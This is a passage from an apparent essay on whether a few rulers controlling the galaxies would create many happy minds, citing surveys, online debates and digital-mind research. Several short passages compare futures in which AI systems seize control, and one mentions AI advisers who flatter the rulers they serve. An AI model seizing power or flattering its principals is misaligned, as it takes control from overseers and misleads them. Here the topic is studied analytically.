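People may think a population would be good but still be unwilling to create it. Caviola and colleagues asked participants what percentage of a population would have to be happy, with the rest unhappy, for it to be better than no population at all. The average answer ranged from 62% to 82%, depending on how intense the feelings were. In preliminary studies, participants required a higher percentage when asked what would make them willing to push a button that created the population.

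The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* puts the average for the button at roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The Center campaigns against suffering and is reporting other people's unpublished results. The average can also be misleading, because a few enormous answers can raise it a lot. Still, a gap between judging and acting is plausible. In a pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of similar pleasure. All but one said no number of happy people would change their mind.

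This reluctance might matter less to a ruler who could prevent nearly all misery. A society with one unhappy person in a million would easily meet a requirement of 100 happy people for each unhappy one. But a ruler who could not be sure of preventing misery might decide to create nobody, and many people would consider that responsible.

Approval also weakens when people have to choose between causes. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Extinction threatens everyone alive, including the participants, so a project that would benefit only people who don't exist yet would probably rank even lower.

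Arguments about large numbers didn't help much either, so someone may accept that 10³⁵ lives are at stake and still not act on it. Coleman and colleagues asked some people how likely a disaster that killed everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this made them set a lower threshold for extinction, with a median probability of 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who weren't asked about the city. But they gave extinction no higher priority against other issues than the second group did. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

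### What these answers tell us about rulers

Few people today spend money on creating strangers, but this is weaker evidence about rulers than it seems, because a ruler who already had everything they wanted would give up almost nothing by creating more happy people. In this respect, answering a questionnaire is closer to a ruler's situation than giving to charity is, since participants give nothing up when they say that more happy people would be better.

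But people usually consider this question only when a psychologist asks it. Hardly anyone wishes unprompted that more strangers existed. A ruler who would rate a happy population 5 out of 7 if asked might never think about it, or might put off the decision for a million years. Creating people in distant galaxies requires someone to launch the probes and choose what they build. Mild approval may not move a ruler to do that, although one with obedient AI systems could start the project with a single instruction.

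We also can't infer much about any particular ruler from the averages, because opinions about the billion-person civilisations varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 points on the seven-point scale. If three rulers were drawn at random from people like those in Spears's study, there would be an 84% chance that at least one preferred the larger population with excellent lives. If each ruler controlled a third of the galaxies, one such ruler might be enough to create an enormous population.

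Caviola's participants were Americans who answer surveys online for less than a dollar. Someone who had taken over the world would differ from them in ambition and experience. Such a person might well favor large populations more than the participants did, and might also care less about whether anyone was happy.

### Attitudes to digital minds

All these questions were about people, but on Bostrom's figures, most of the lives the galaxies could support would be digital. Surveys about digital minds mostly cover whether they will exist and whether they would matter. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports forecasts from 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, 65% that someone will create them by 2100, and 20% that someone will by 2030. They disagreed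 about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall. People who think digital minds are likely or important may have been more willing to take part, so the forecasts could be too high.

Ordinary people seem fairly open to the idea that a digital mind could matter for its own sake. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked 767 members of the American public how much various capacities contribute to a being's claim to moral consideration. For the capacity to have emotions, 44% chose "a great deal", compared with 39% for experiences that feel good or bad and 25% for intelligence. People who chose "a great deal" for emotions or for good and bad experiences should give some weight to a digital mind's interests if they believe it has feelings.

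Rulers who think digital minds matter may still not want to create any, just as someone who thinks dogs matter may not want there to be more dogs. Concern for digital minds could even make a ruler less likely to create them, if the ruler feared they would suffer or that nobody could tell whether they did. A ruler who thought digital minds felt nothing would have no reason to create them for their own sake, but might create a great many as tools.

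Some evidence suggests that people would treat digital minds as more than objects, but very little suggests that they want vast numbers of such minds to exist. A ruler who shared the public's mild approval of extra happy people might apply it only to humans, and so forgo nearly all the lives in Bostrom's estimate.

### Happy minds by design or by accident

In 2024, people interested in AI safety debated online whether humans would create many happy minds. They began by comparing a future in which AI systems serve people and share their preferences with one in which AI systems have their own preferences and end up in control. One participant argued that on the total view it's unclear which future is better, largely because people show so little interest in filling the universe with happy minds.

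This sceptic pointed out that few people are total utilitarians, who want to maximise total welfare. Apart from wanting children, which is becoming less common, most people rarely express a strong wish to add conscious beings to the world. When people do create such beings, they usually intend to use them, as with animals raised for meat. Many people also have values that conflict with creating more of them. For example, they would rather keep wild places natural than build data centres there to run vast numbers of conscious AI systems. As far as the sceptic knew, no country had proposed the drastic measures a strict total utilitarian might favour to raise the birth rate, such as letting parents sell their children's labour.

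The sceptic therefore expected people with obedient AI systems to spend mainly on themselves and their families. The AI workers who produced this wealth might be conscious, but only if conscious workers were more efficient. Efficiency would matter just as much in an economy that AI systems ran for themselves, so human control would not obviously produce more consciousness.

A critic replied that what happens by accident in the economy hardly matters, because nearly all the value would come from people who set out to create good lives. The critic's reason was that a computer can produce far more welfare running minds designed to flourish than running minds designed to operate a factory. Suppose that 1% of all computing power goes to minds designed to flourish and 99% to an ordinary economy, and that the first use yields a thousand times as much welfare per unit of computation. The 1% then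 produces about 91% of all welfare.

On this view, what most people want matters much less than what share of resources the few altruists control. The critic thought this share might already be substantial if we weight people by wealth and count as altruists those who say they want to reflect on their values and to help in proportion to the number of lives affected. The critic wasn't certain of this, but thought altruists might also cheaply buy computing power that others didn't want.

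The sceptic answered that happiness is worth the same whatever the motive behind it. An AI system that makes itself blissful for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as an altruist who creates an equally blissful mind. We therefore can't treat the welfare from selfish consumption as negligible. The critic replied that selfish beings have no reason to make more beings. Ten billion humans who spent everything on themselves would produce welfare very inefficiently, however happy they were.

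The sceptic saw this as another possible advantage for AI systems. If people with obedient AI remained few and rich, a much larger population of AI systems with lower incomes could contain more welfare. The critic thought both amounts of welfare would be negligible compared with what deliberate effort could achieve. The critic also doubted that AI systems trained by current methods would want pleasant experiences for themselves, since they might care only about bringing about certain outcomes. The sceptic still saw no strong reason to expect humans to make deliberate efforts to create good lives more often than AI systems would.

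The critic is right that the number of minds matters more than luxury, and this applies even more to a few rulers than to ten billion consumers. If the rulers kept a small court and left most galaxies unused, those galaxies would have no workers who might happen to be happy and so make up for the court's small size. A ruler who built monuments across the galaxies might employ vast numbers of conscious AI systems, but they would be created to build and might not enjoy it.

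The critic's optimism, however, depends on there being many owners, since among billions of people some will want to create good lives. Suppose 1% of people would fill their galaxies with flourishing minds. If everyone owned an equal part of the universe, about 1% of the galaxies would be filled. If one random person owned everything, there would be a 1% chance that all the galaxies would be filled and a 99% chance that almost none would. On the total view, the expected value is the same in both cases, but the most likely result under a single ruler is a much emptier universe.

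### Keeping human values or drawing new ones

Another participant in the debate defended human control without guessing how much altruists would own. They argued that we know some humans are total utilitarians but don't know what AI systems with their own preferences would want, so it would be odd to expect total utilitarianism to do better under AI control.

The defender illustrated this with a toy model. Suppose that there are a million possible sets of values, that humans hold a thousand of them with equal weight, and that total utilitarianism is one of the thousand. AI systems that served humans would then give it a weight of 1/1,000. Now suppose that AI systems draw S sets of values at random from the million and weight them equally. The chance that total utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and its weight if it is included is 1/S. Its expected weight is

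(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000,

however many sets the AI systems draw. Keeping human values therefore gives total utilitarianism a thousand times as much weight as drawing new ones.

The sceptic objected that the same reasoning would apply to our grandchildren, whose values we don't know either. The sceptic added that utilitarianism barely existed as a movement 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it may not last. The defender agreed that it would be bad if future people saw glory only in war and in enslaving their enemies, but expected future humans' values to stay closer to ours than those of AI systems, because we share much more background with future humans.

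They then argued about whether AI systems would draw their values at random. The sceptic thought they wouldn't, because developers train them on human writing and shape them to behave well. Creating many good experiences is also a fairly simple aim that other intelligent beings might arrive at independently. Humans are not very utilitarian, so AI systems could easily be at least as utilitarian.

The defender replied that some humans are utilitarians probably partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that AI systems might lack either. The sceptic expected sophisticated AI systems to be conscious, for roughly the same reasons that animals are, and had the impression that people with less emotional empathy were, if anything, more likely to be utilitarians. The defender didn't think that patterns among humans, nearly all of whom have some empathy, told us much about beings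 that might have none.

The sceptic also suggested that AI systems might lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism, such as a love of untouched nature. The defender replied that they might equally lack the intuitions that support it. By the end, the sceptic accepted there were some weak reasons to expect humans to be more utilitarian. Part of the disagreement was about words. The sceptic had been imagining docile AI systems whose preferences differed from ours about as much as an employee's differ from an employer's, and the defender said the two of them might agree about such systems.

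The defender seems to have the better argument if we know nothing about what the AI systems want. But doing better than a random draw is a low standard. In the toy model, a thousandth of the resources go to total utilitarian goals under human control, so a total utilitarian should prefer human control but still expect nearly all the resources to go to other goals.

Rule by a few would also preserve only those few people's values. If one random person from the toy model took control, total utilitarianism would have a one in a thousand chance of shaping the whole universe. Its expected weight would again be 1/1,000, as long as ambition, wealth and willingness to seize power were unrelated to a person's values. They are probably related, but the model doesn't show in which direction.

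### The large populations that powerful people want

Some powerful people talk about creating vast populations. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, said in a 2019 speech that the solar system could support a trillion people, and proposed that they live in giant rotating habitats. A trillion people, replaced every century for a billion years, would come to 10¹⁹ lives. That is a million times as many as in a court of a million over the same period, but Bostrom's estimate for biological humans across the reachable universe is 10¹⁶ times larger still.

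Bezos wants a very large population partly for what it would produce. He said that a trillion people would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. But with superintelligent AI, a ruler could have symphonies and physics without a trillion people. A ruler who wanted a large population for its geniuses would lose that reason just when he or she became able to create such a population.

Elon Musk often says that he wants to spread the light of consciousness beyond Earth and increase its scope and scale. One of his two main reasons is that a self-sustaining city on Mars could survive a disaster on Earth. He has suggested that such a city might need about a million people, which is again the size of a small court. His other reason is that more consciousness would help us understand the universe, or at least learn what to ask about it. Superintelligent AI could take over that work too,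 whether or not it was conscious.

Bezos and Musk have both put a lot of money into rockets, so they are serious about these ambitions, although their companies also stand to gain from them. Their ambitions are evidence that some very powerful people find a large civilisation more inspiring than a small one. The two men seem quite unlike the survey participants who wanted 1.5 million people.

But wanting many minds to exist is different from caring whether their lives go well. Someone who wants discoveries might prefer miserable people who make many to happy people who make none, while someone who cares about welfare would want the happy people and not the miserable ones. A ruler who wanted consciousness to spread for its own sake could even count a galaxy full of suffering minds as a success.

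## What rulers would want other minds for, and how those minds would fare

A ruler who doesn't care whether happy strangers exist might still create minds because they are useful. For most of history, rulers wanted more people mainly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and workers.

### Why rulers wanted many subjects

Egypt had census lists as early as the 11th century BC. According to *Population Thought, History of*, an encyclopedia article, such lists remained little more than an aid to taxation and conscription for nearly three thousand years. In the 16th and 17th centuries, mercantilist writers, who advised European rulers on trade and revenue, developed the doctrine that a state's greatness depends on a large population.

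*A economia política da população* (Suprinyak, 2008) traces this doctrine in England. William Petty thought a prince should be judged by the number, skill and industry of his people rather than the extent of his territory. Charles Davenant called human bodies "the most valuable Treasure of a Country". Josiah Child claimed that most civilised nations were rich or poor in proportion to how many people they had, however fertile their land. Suprinyak argues that these writers valued people for their labour, which they had come to see as the source of wealth, as well as for armies.

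The doctrine gave rulers a reason to treat their subjects tolerably. Petty reasoned that a state that killed, maimed or jailed its people punished itself by losing their labour, so he recommended fines where possible. Other writers warned that people under a bad ruler would feel too insecure to have children, which became an argument against tyranny. But the doctrine gave subjects little protection, because a ruler could want millions of them and also want them poor. Most economic writers before the middle of the 18th century took it for granted that workers would earn just enough to live on.

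### Decree 770

Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ruled communist Romania, tried to get more workers by forcing women to have more children. His government feared a shortage of labour for its new industries. By 1965 Romanian women were having an average of 1.9 children, according to the research project Transforming Anxieties of Ageing. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows notes that contraceptives were almost unobtainable and that there were four abortions for every live birth in 1966. That year Ceaușescu issued Decree 770, which restricted abortion to a few cases, such as when the woman had been raped, her life was in danger, or she already had four children in her care.

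Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*, a text from the US Library of Congress, reports that live births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967. Legal abortions fell from over a million in 1965 to 52,000, partly because the government stationed police in hospitals. It also imposed a special tax on childless people over 25 and allowed only 28 divorces in 1967, compared with 26,000 the year before. The commentator Lyman Stone points out that new taxes and benefits also gave people more financial reason to have children, so the abortion rules may not explain the whole increase in births.

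By 1983 births had fallen to 321,489 and abortions again outnumbered them, although spending on incentives had risen by 470% since 1967. The government responded with monthly gynaecological examinations and "demographic command units" that questioned childless couples about their sex lives. The birth rate rose only slightly, from 14.3 per 1,000 people in 1983 to 16 in 1985. Ceaușescu wanted more people but did little to make their lives good, and the restrictions had increased deaths among mothers and infants.

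Ceaușescu's drive to raise Romania's birth rate failed largely because it depended on millions of women who didn't want more children in cold, crowded flats. A ruler who could copy digital workers would not need anyone's cooperation. Romania's extra 250,000 births in 1967 took a police campaign, whereas a ruler with enough hardware could make that many copies with one instruction, but would still need a reason to do it.

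### When machines do the work

If machines did the work and the fighting, rulers would not need subjects for either, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that AI could also replace citizens in running the legal system. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, compares this situation to that of states that live off oil, which have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their citizens' labour. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

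Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent a good deal of their oil income on their citizens, which suggests that rulers may provide for people whose taxes they don't need. But a ruler who supports existing people out of affection, habit or fear of revolt still has no practical reason to create more.

Rulers could still want other minds for labor if the machines that do the work are conscious. The number of minds would then depend on how much work the rulers wanted done. A million courtiers with a thousand conscious servants each would have a billion servants, which is small by cosmic standards. But heavy industry near a single star could employ far more. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, a star could power 10²⁵ human-like digital minds at once, so a thousandth of its output could power 10²². A court that left nearly every galaxy unused might therefore still have a vast workforce that its members never saw.

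If these workers felt anything, their welfare could easily matter more than the courtiers'.

### Company, worship and variety

Rulers with unconscious machines to do the work might still want company, but one person has time to meet only a limited number of people. Someone who lived for a million years, never slept and met a new person every hour would meet about 9 billion people. Bostrom's estimate for biological lives is about 10²⁵ times larger. Most people would also rather spend time with old friends than meet a stranger every hour.

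Experts have made a similar point about digital companions. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts what share of digital minds would be designed for human-like conversation ten years after the first one exists. The median answer was 10%, and one reason given for low answers was that each customer might want only one companion. But about a third of the experts expected most digital minds to be designed for such conversation.

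A ruler who wants admiration could need more minds, because admirers don't have to meet the person they admire. The ruler might value a trillion worshippers twice as much as half a trillion. Nobody can picture either crowd, so the ruler probably wouldn't feel the difference, but several rulers might compare their numbers and try to outdo one another. A religious ruler might also believe that a god values every additional worshipper, and so have a reason to keep creating them in galaxies the ruler would never see.

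A ruler might get little pleasure from the praise of minds programmed to adore them, though, because people usually value praise more from someone who could have withheld it. Other rulers might not mind, since dictators have often enjoyed praise from people who had no choice about giving it.

A third reason is variety. A ruler with endless time might tire of a single court and want to visit new cities, hear new music and watch unfamiliar ways of life develop. Suppose the ruler visited a new civilisation of ten million people every year for a billion years, each with a thousand years of history before the visit. If each life lasted a century, this would take about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten thousand times as many as in a court of a million people over the same period, but only one part in 10¹⁸ of Bostrom's biological estimate. Variety would therefore lead a ruler to fill the galaxies only if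 the ruler wanted it to exist even where nobody came to see it.

Convincing imitations of minds might satisfy many of these wants. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* disagreed about how strong the demand for real experience would be. Some expected people to prefer companions who feel something, while others saw little point in making a mind conscious if nobody could tell the difference. The median expert thought people would intentionally create 37% of digital minds, but many answers were close to 0% or 100%.

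*Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems*, a commentary on a podcast interview, gives a reason to think that imitation minds would be enough for company. Shulman expects people to regard an AI companion as a creature once it can remember them, stay in character and appear on video. If such companions feel nothing, a ruler could fill a palace with them and be the only conscious being there. According to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, even a perfect emulation of a brain on an ordinary computer would feel nothing. A ruler who accepted that theory but wanted conscious friends would keep biological ones.

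A ruler who wanted sincere worship would find imitations less satisfactory, because a worshipper without experience can't feel devotion. But even sincere worship doesn't require a good life. The ruler might make the worshippers' devotion as intense as possible and leave out everything else that people enjoy.

### Rivals and distance

New minds could also become rivals. Machiavelli observed that large populations tended towards dissent and sedition, because competing nobles could each recruit followers among the common people. Rulers could try to design minds that never rebelled, but they would have to trust the design. Copies of a mind would share its flaws, so a single mistake could turn a trillion loyal subjects against their rulers.

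Settlements in space would be especially hard to control. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* predicts that a central government would want to ban independent colonies or tightly control them. Such colonies could change their values, let their populations explode and outcompete industries at home. Their existence would also lower the status of the central rulers. *Our Likely Future Filter* adds that if free expeditions settled other stars, Earth might soon have to fight for control of the galaxy.

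The speed of light makes these problems worse. If a colony 25 light years away revolted, the ruler would hear about it 25 years later, and a fleet would need at least another 25 years to get there. If the colony were on the other side of the Milky Way, the news and the fleet could take about 200,000 years in total. A governor with a garrison could keep order for a while, but might then wonder why anyone there should obey a ruler who could not punish them within their lifetimes.

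Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) uses the term "galactic anarchy" for a future in which anyone can set up their own society in space. It notes that time and distance make it far harder for a central authority to enforce the law there than on Earth, and it proposes superintelligent surveillance on every probe as a solution. This surveillance would resemble the exactly copied enforcers that Bostrom and Shulman describe, and it would let a ruler's orders travel with the settlers.

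Daniel Deudney argued in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that expanding into space would create unacceptable risks of interplanetary war and totalitarian government. Crawford replies in *Brightening the Skies* that the risks are serious but that people could reduce them. A ruler who already governed without anyone's consent would worry more about war than about totalitarianism, so Deudney's argument could persuade such a ruler not to expand into space.

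But fear of rivals is a weak reason to leave the most distant galaxies empty. About nine tenths of the reachable galaxies are too far away for anyone to return from, so even a hostile empire there could never attack a ruler who stayed on Earth. The ruler would only have to make sure that settlers did not stop somewhere closer.

### Expanding to keep others out

Rulers could also expand out of fear. If aliens are spreading towards us, a ruler who stays in the solar system may one day have powerful neighbours. Rulers might therefore send probes to claim a wide zone around Earth, just as states have claimed border provinces mainly for defence.

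A defensive zone would need to cover at most the nearest tenth of the galaxies, because by the time a probe got any further, nobody setting out from there could reach Earth. The zone would not need civilians, and telescopes, weapons and machines to repair them might be enough. If those machines felt nothing, the zone would contain no more welfare than its galaxies did before.

Rulers might also want scientific information. Probes could survey distant galaxies and send back their findings from any galaxy close enough for a signal to return. Like defence, this is a reason to send machines, and whether anyone would live where they landed is a largely separate question. These practical motives could still matter a great deal, because they would overcome the rulers' inertia. Once probes were on their way, someone would have to decide what the probes should do after finishing their original task.

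### Good lives as cargo

A ruler racing aliens or other rulers might worry that creating good lives would slow the probes down. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, argued that if nothing can travel faster than light, selection may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave. Groups that used everything they found to launch more and faster probes would outpace those that stopped to enjoy themselves, and would take most of the territory.

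A 2012 online debate was about how serious this problem is. The optimist imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time from neighbouring stars in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into many people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and they produce much less welfare, or even misery.

The optimist argued that the Eudaimonians could compete almost equally well by waiting. They would first expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use their resources for good lives. Their probes would need to carry instructions to do this, but any probe would already carry an AI system, star maps and a huge library of technical information. The instructions might add a billionth to the data. Since data storage would be only a small part of a probe's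 mass, they might slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by

10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 light years.

Random differences in the journeys, such as collisions with meteorites, would matter more than that.

The Eudaimonians' penalty would have to be very small if the Locusts were really racing them. If the Eudaimonians start h light years ahead in some direction and their instructions slow them by a fraction s, the Locusts overtake them after about h/s light years. With a head start of 10 light years and a slowdown of a trillionth, that point is 10 trillion light years away, far beyond the reachable universe. With a slowdown of a thousandth, it is only 10,000 light years away, and the Locusts get to nearly every distant galaxy first. The two sides share the universe roughly equally only if the slowdown is less than about a billionth.

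A ruler without competitors could accept a much longer delay. If the instructions slowed every probe by 0.1%, the volume within reach would shrink by only about 0.3%.

Hanson worried that settlers would take apart whole solar systems for a tiny chance of sending one more probe to the frontier, so the optimist also had to explain why the Eudaimonians wouldn't have to use up everything they owned to keep up. The optimist agreed that they might do some of this early on, when one extra probe could found many colonies. But an extra probe would achieve less as the universe filled up, and the last settlers to arrive would have no reason to use up their galaxy because they would have nowhere further to go.

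One commenter accepted the strategy in principle but objected that it required a lot of foresight and self-control. The reply was that building self-control into a machine is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. Another commenter asked whether anyone could write an instruction to maximise welfare. The optimist answered that this was a separate problem and that the probes could carry an order to obey further instructions, which would travel behind the frontier.

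The most persistent critic doubted that the instructions would survive, because some copies might mutate, stop caring about happiness and spread faster than the others. The optimist replied that digital machines can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so they would mutate far less than living things. The critic also thought settlers might have to devote everything to defence. The optimist accepted that attackers could spoil plans that took trillions of years, but said the settlers could use up a star system's resources on computation before anyone arrived.

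The critic also raised the possibility that the probes themselves would suffer, imagining that running out of energy might feel like starving to death. The optimist replied that probes would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so a galaxy full of happy people would outweigh any suffering in the probes. The critic eventually accepted that his view had probably been too pessimistic.

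His remaining doubt, the most important one for human rulers, is that someone has to include the instructions despite getting no benefit from them. The optimist thought that nobody would be excited to send out machines that only multiply, so people would want their probes to build something worthwhile at the end. That seems likely, but they might choose a private paradise or a temple, which would fit into the same trillionth of a probe. The argument shows that a ruler who expands for defence could add good lives using almost no extra resources, but not why the ruler would want to.

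### Servants designed to be content

A ruler who did populate the galaxies might fill them with servants or worshippers. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that willingly work as servants, enjoy it and never complain. Such lives might still be bad. Many oppressed groups have improved their position by protesting, striking and persuading others. Minds designed to be content would never do the same, so nobody would hear from them if something was wrong.

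Whether these servants flourish depends on what makes a life good. If it is pleasure, or getting what one wants, a servant who delights in every task does as well as an equally happy free person. If a good life also requires freedom, or projects of one's own, the servant lacks something important, though its life may still be much better than no life. On the total view, a universe of such servants could be enormously valuable, even if the ruler made them for selfish reasons.

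Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give AI systems particular motives. But they argue that consent isn't always enough to protect a digital mind, because its designers can engineer that consent. If there was demand for its labour, an unusually compliant mind could also copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass. They propose that people create minds likely to approve of having been created, and avoid creating a miserable mind even if it would approve.

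Rulers would often have practical reasons to make their servants happy. A contented servant is less likely to rebel, and some of the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* thought happier minds might be more productive and stable. Training might also link success at a task to pleasure, so a mind that did its job well would enjoy it by default.

But training could rely on pain. *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* describes little mining robots on asteroids that suffer whenever they miss a speck of dust. Shulman was imagining what an AI system might build after seizing power, but human rulers could do the same if it was convenient, just as people created factory farms without wanting chickens to suffer. Workers in Petty's England were not cheap to replace, but a ruler could restore any worn-out mind from a saved copy, so ill-treatment would no longer lose the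 labour that Petty wanted to preserve.

Rulers might not know that their servants were unhappy. Bostrom and Shulman note that people could imprison, copy and mistreat minds entirely inside a computer, where nobody would see. Developers already train chatbots to deny having feelings or desires, and Shulman worries that future systems could go on denying them even if they had them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report any crime and then forget everything else it saw. This could work well in a society with independent courts, but under a few rulers the inspector would report to the people it was meant to check.

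### Minds made to suffer

Some rulers might create miserable minds on purpose. In a recent online discussion about who should control AI, one participant argued that the powerful would want to lord it over others as well as be charitable. Some powerless people might end up in pleasant places, but many would live under someone less kind.

Another participant thought power had historically made people sadistic and that regimes were often far crueller than their aims required. At present, killing an enemy is an easy way to remove a threat. A ruler with no threats left might find killing boring and prefer punishments that last much longer. Neither participant tried to prove these historical claims, and whether cruel people are more likely to gain power is a separate question. But death has limited how long every earlier tyrant could make a victim suffer, and technology would remove that limit.

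A sadistic ruler would probably not fill a galaxy with victims for pleasure, because one person can watch only so much suffering, just as a sociable ruler can spend time with only so many friends. Ideology is more dangerous because it has no such limit. A ruler who believed that heretics deserved endless torment could torment trillions of copies of them without ever watching. Rulers might also create suffering to threaten one another.

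Entertainment is a less extreme case. A ruler might enjoy historical dramas with real battles, or games with characters who feel pain. Bostrom and Shulman oppose creating minds that suffer for entertainment. They suggest that happy digital actors could play people in pain, as human actors do, or that programs that feel nothing could imitate suffering. These substitutes would satisfy a ruler who liked exciting stories, but not one who wanted the pain to be real. Bostrom and Shulman add that a digital actor who imagined a character in enough detail might accidentally create a second mind that really suffered.

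The optimist in the 2012 debate thought people would compensate for much of the suffering they caused. People like to make up for their wrongs when it takes little sacrifice, as when they buy carbon offsets or, in the past, Catholic indulgences. Someone who ran cruel games could devote a small amount of computing power to minds designed only for happiness. Because the games would not be designed to maximise suffering, these minds might produce far more happiness per unit of computation than the games produced suffering. If they produced a thousand times as much, a ruler who used 1% of all computing power for the games would need to use just over 0.001% for the happy minds to outweigh the suffering.

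The optimist expected existing trends against cruelty to continue, helped by inventions such as meat grown without animals. The optimist also thought that even if most people didn't care, a passionate minority with its own property could pay for happiness. The critic had found most people he talked to indifferent to creating suffering indirectly, and he saw no reason to trust human nature to produce more pleasure than pain.

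The offset argument works better for a society of many owners than for a few rulers. If one person owned everything, there would be no minority with property of its own. People also buy offsets because they feel guilty or want to look good, and a ruler who enjoyed cruelty might feel no guilt and have nobody to impress. Even if the ruler did buy offsets, the victims would be no better off. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for misery would reject the argument altogether.

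### What experts expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts to forecast the overall welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one exists. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The 52 who answered gave a median of 5 and a mean of 4.4. About 20% expected overall welfare to be negative.

The hopeful experts thought that designers might deliberately make digital minds happy, or that the minds could change themselves to avoid bad experiences. The others expected people to treat the minds as tools, give them dull work and neglect their welfare while trying to make them useful or obedient. The median expert thought only 10% of digital welfare would occur before a system was put into use, but a few worried that suffering in training could outweigh everything else.

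These forecasts are only a rough guide to how digital minds would fare under cosmic rulers. They cover a single decade, and the experts expected companies to produce most of the digital minds (the median estimate was 65%). Companies have to deal with customers, competitors and governments. A ruler with none of these could treat digital minds much better or much worse than companies would.

The possible scale makes a 20% minority worth taking seriously. The median expert expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion people within five years of the first one. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, cites a suggestion by the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley that digital suffering could quickly grow far larger than other suffering. One reason is that a fast enough digital mind could go through many lifetimes of experience in a few hours.

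### When a large population is worse than a small court

On the total view, a large population is worse than a small court if its total welfare is lower. Suppose that a share p of the people in the large population have miserable lives at level −m and the rest have happy lives at level h. The average is

(1 − p)h − pm,

which falls below zero when p is greater than h/(h + m). If there are 10⁵⁸ lives, the court's own happiness hardly affects the comparison. The court's 10¹³ happy lives would outweigh the large population only if that population's average were negative or almost exactly zero.

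The share of miserable lives that makes the total negative depends on how bad those lives are:

| How bad a miserable life is, compared with how good a happy one is | Share of miserable lives at which the total reaches zero |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 times as bad | 9.1% |
| 100 times as bad | 1% |
| 1,000 times as bad | 0.1% |

Filling the universe with mostly happy people could still be worse than leaving it empty if one in a hundred lived in an artificial hell. This depends heavily on whether designers could make suffering much more intense than happiness. Human pain may be a poor guide, because evolution shaped it and a designer could change how intense both suffering and happiness can get.

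A small court would also be exposed to this danger, because its servants count too. Suppose its conscious workers used a thousandth of one star's energy output for a billion years, and each lived for a century. There would be about 10²⁹ such lives, or 10¹⁶ for every courtier who ever lived. Even if all the other galaxies were idle, the outcome would be far worse than an empty universe if those workers were even slightly miserable.

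## Whether advice, reflection and bargaining would change the outcome

Rulers who want only a small court when they take power may later change their minds. They could ask a superintelligent AI what would be worth doing with the galaxies, and could think about the answer for a million years while losing only about 0.02% of the galaxies. If several people ruled together, one who cared about strangers could also bargain with those who didn't.

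### The dictator with wise advisers

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects the view that a dictator would usually ask AI advisers how best to use the galaxies and then follow their advice, though a surprising number of people who read early drafts held it. In this scenario, the dictator already has everything they want for themselves, and the advisers understand ethics better than any human philosopher and are less biased. The dictator finds their answer convincing and tells them to go ahead. If events would usually go this way, it would hardly matter who seized power.

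Good advice could change some rulers' minds, because many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Some reasons for keeping a population small also depend on factual beliefs. A ruler might worry about crowding, as some of Caviola's survey participants did, or might wrongly believe that digital minds feel nothing. Good advisers could correct such mistakes. They might also make progress on questions that humans have failed to answer. Bostrom once suggested that even our most celebrated philosophers are barely able to do philosophy at all.

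But the dictator in this story is unusual in wanting to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting to do good de dicto. A ruler who wants to do good de re wants some particular thing, such as protecting wild places, and happens to think it is best. They would keep protecting wild places even if they learned that something else was better. Only a de dicto motive gives a ruler a reason to ask the advisers an open question and act on whatever they answer.

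### Why good advice might not help

Forethought doubts that many people have this motive. Few of us act as though we know very little about morality and are eager to learn. We want more of the things we already like, often including our own power. A selfish ruler would ask the advisers how to live longer or stay in power, and might never ask them what is good, even if they all agreed on the answer.

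Other rulers would ask for advice but exclude some of the answers in advance. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and want to hear how to carry out their plans rather than why the plans are wrong. A ruler might similarly tell an AI system to reflect on ethics but to assume that a particular religion is true, or that only biological humans matter. On Bostrom's figures, the second assumption would exclude all but one in 10²³ of the possible lives. A participant in *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session with Moorhouse, worries that early AI advisers may be incompetent at philosophy or flatter the people they advise. Rulers who train their AI systems to be loyal seem especially likely to get flattery.

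A ruler could also hear the right answer and ignore it. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. You might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no reason to put your partner's interests above a stranger's, but you would probably still buy the present. The advisers might not even be able to explain their answer. If they needed the equivalent of a million years to reach it, explaining it to a ruler could be like explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters.

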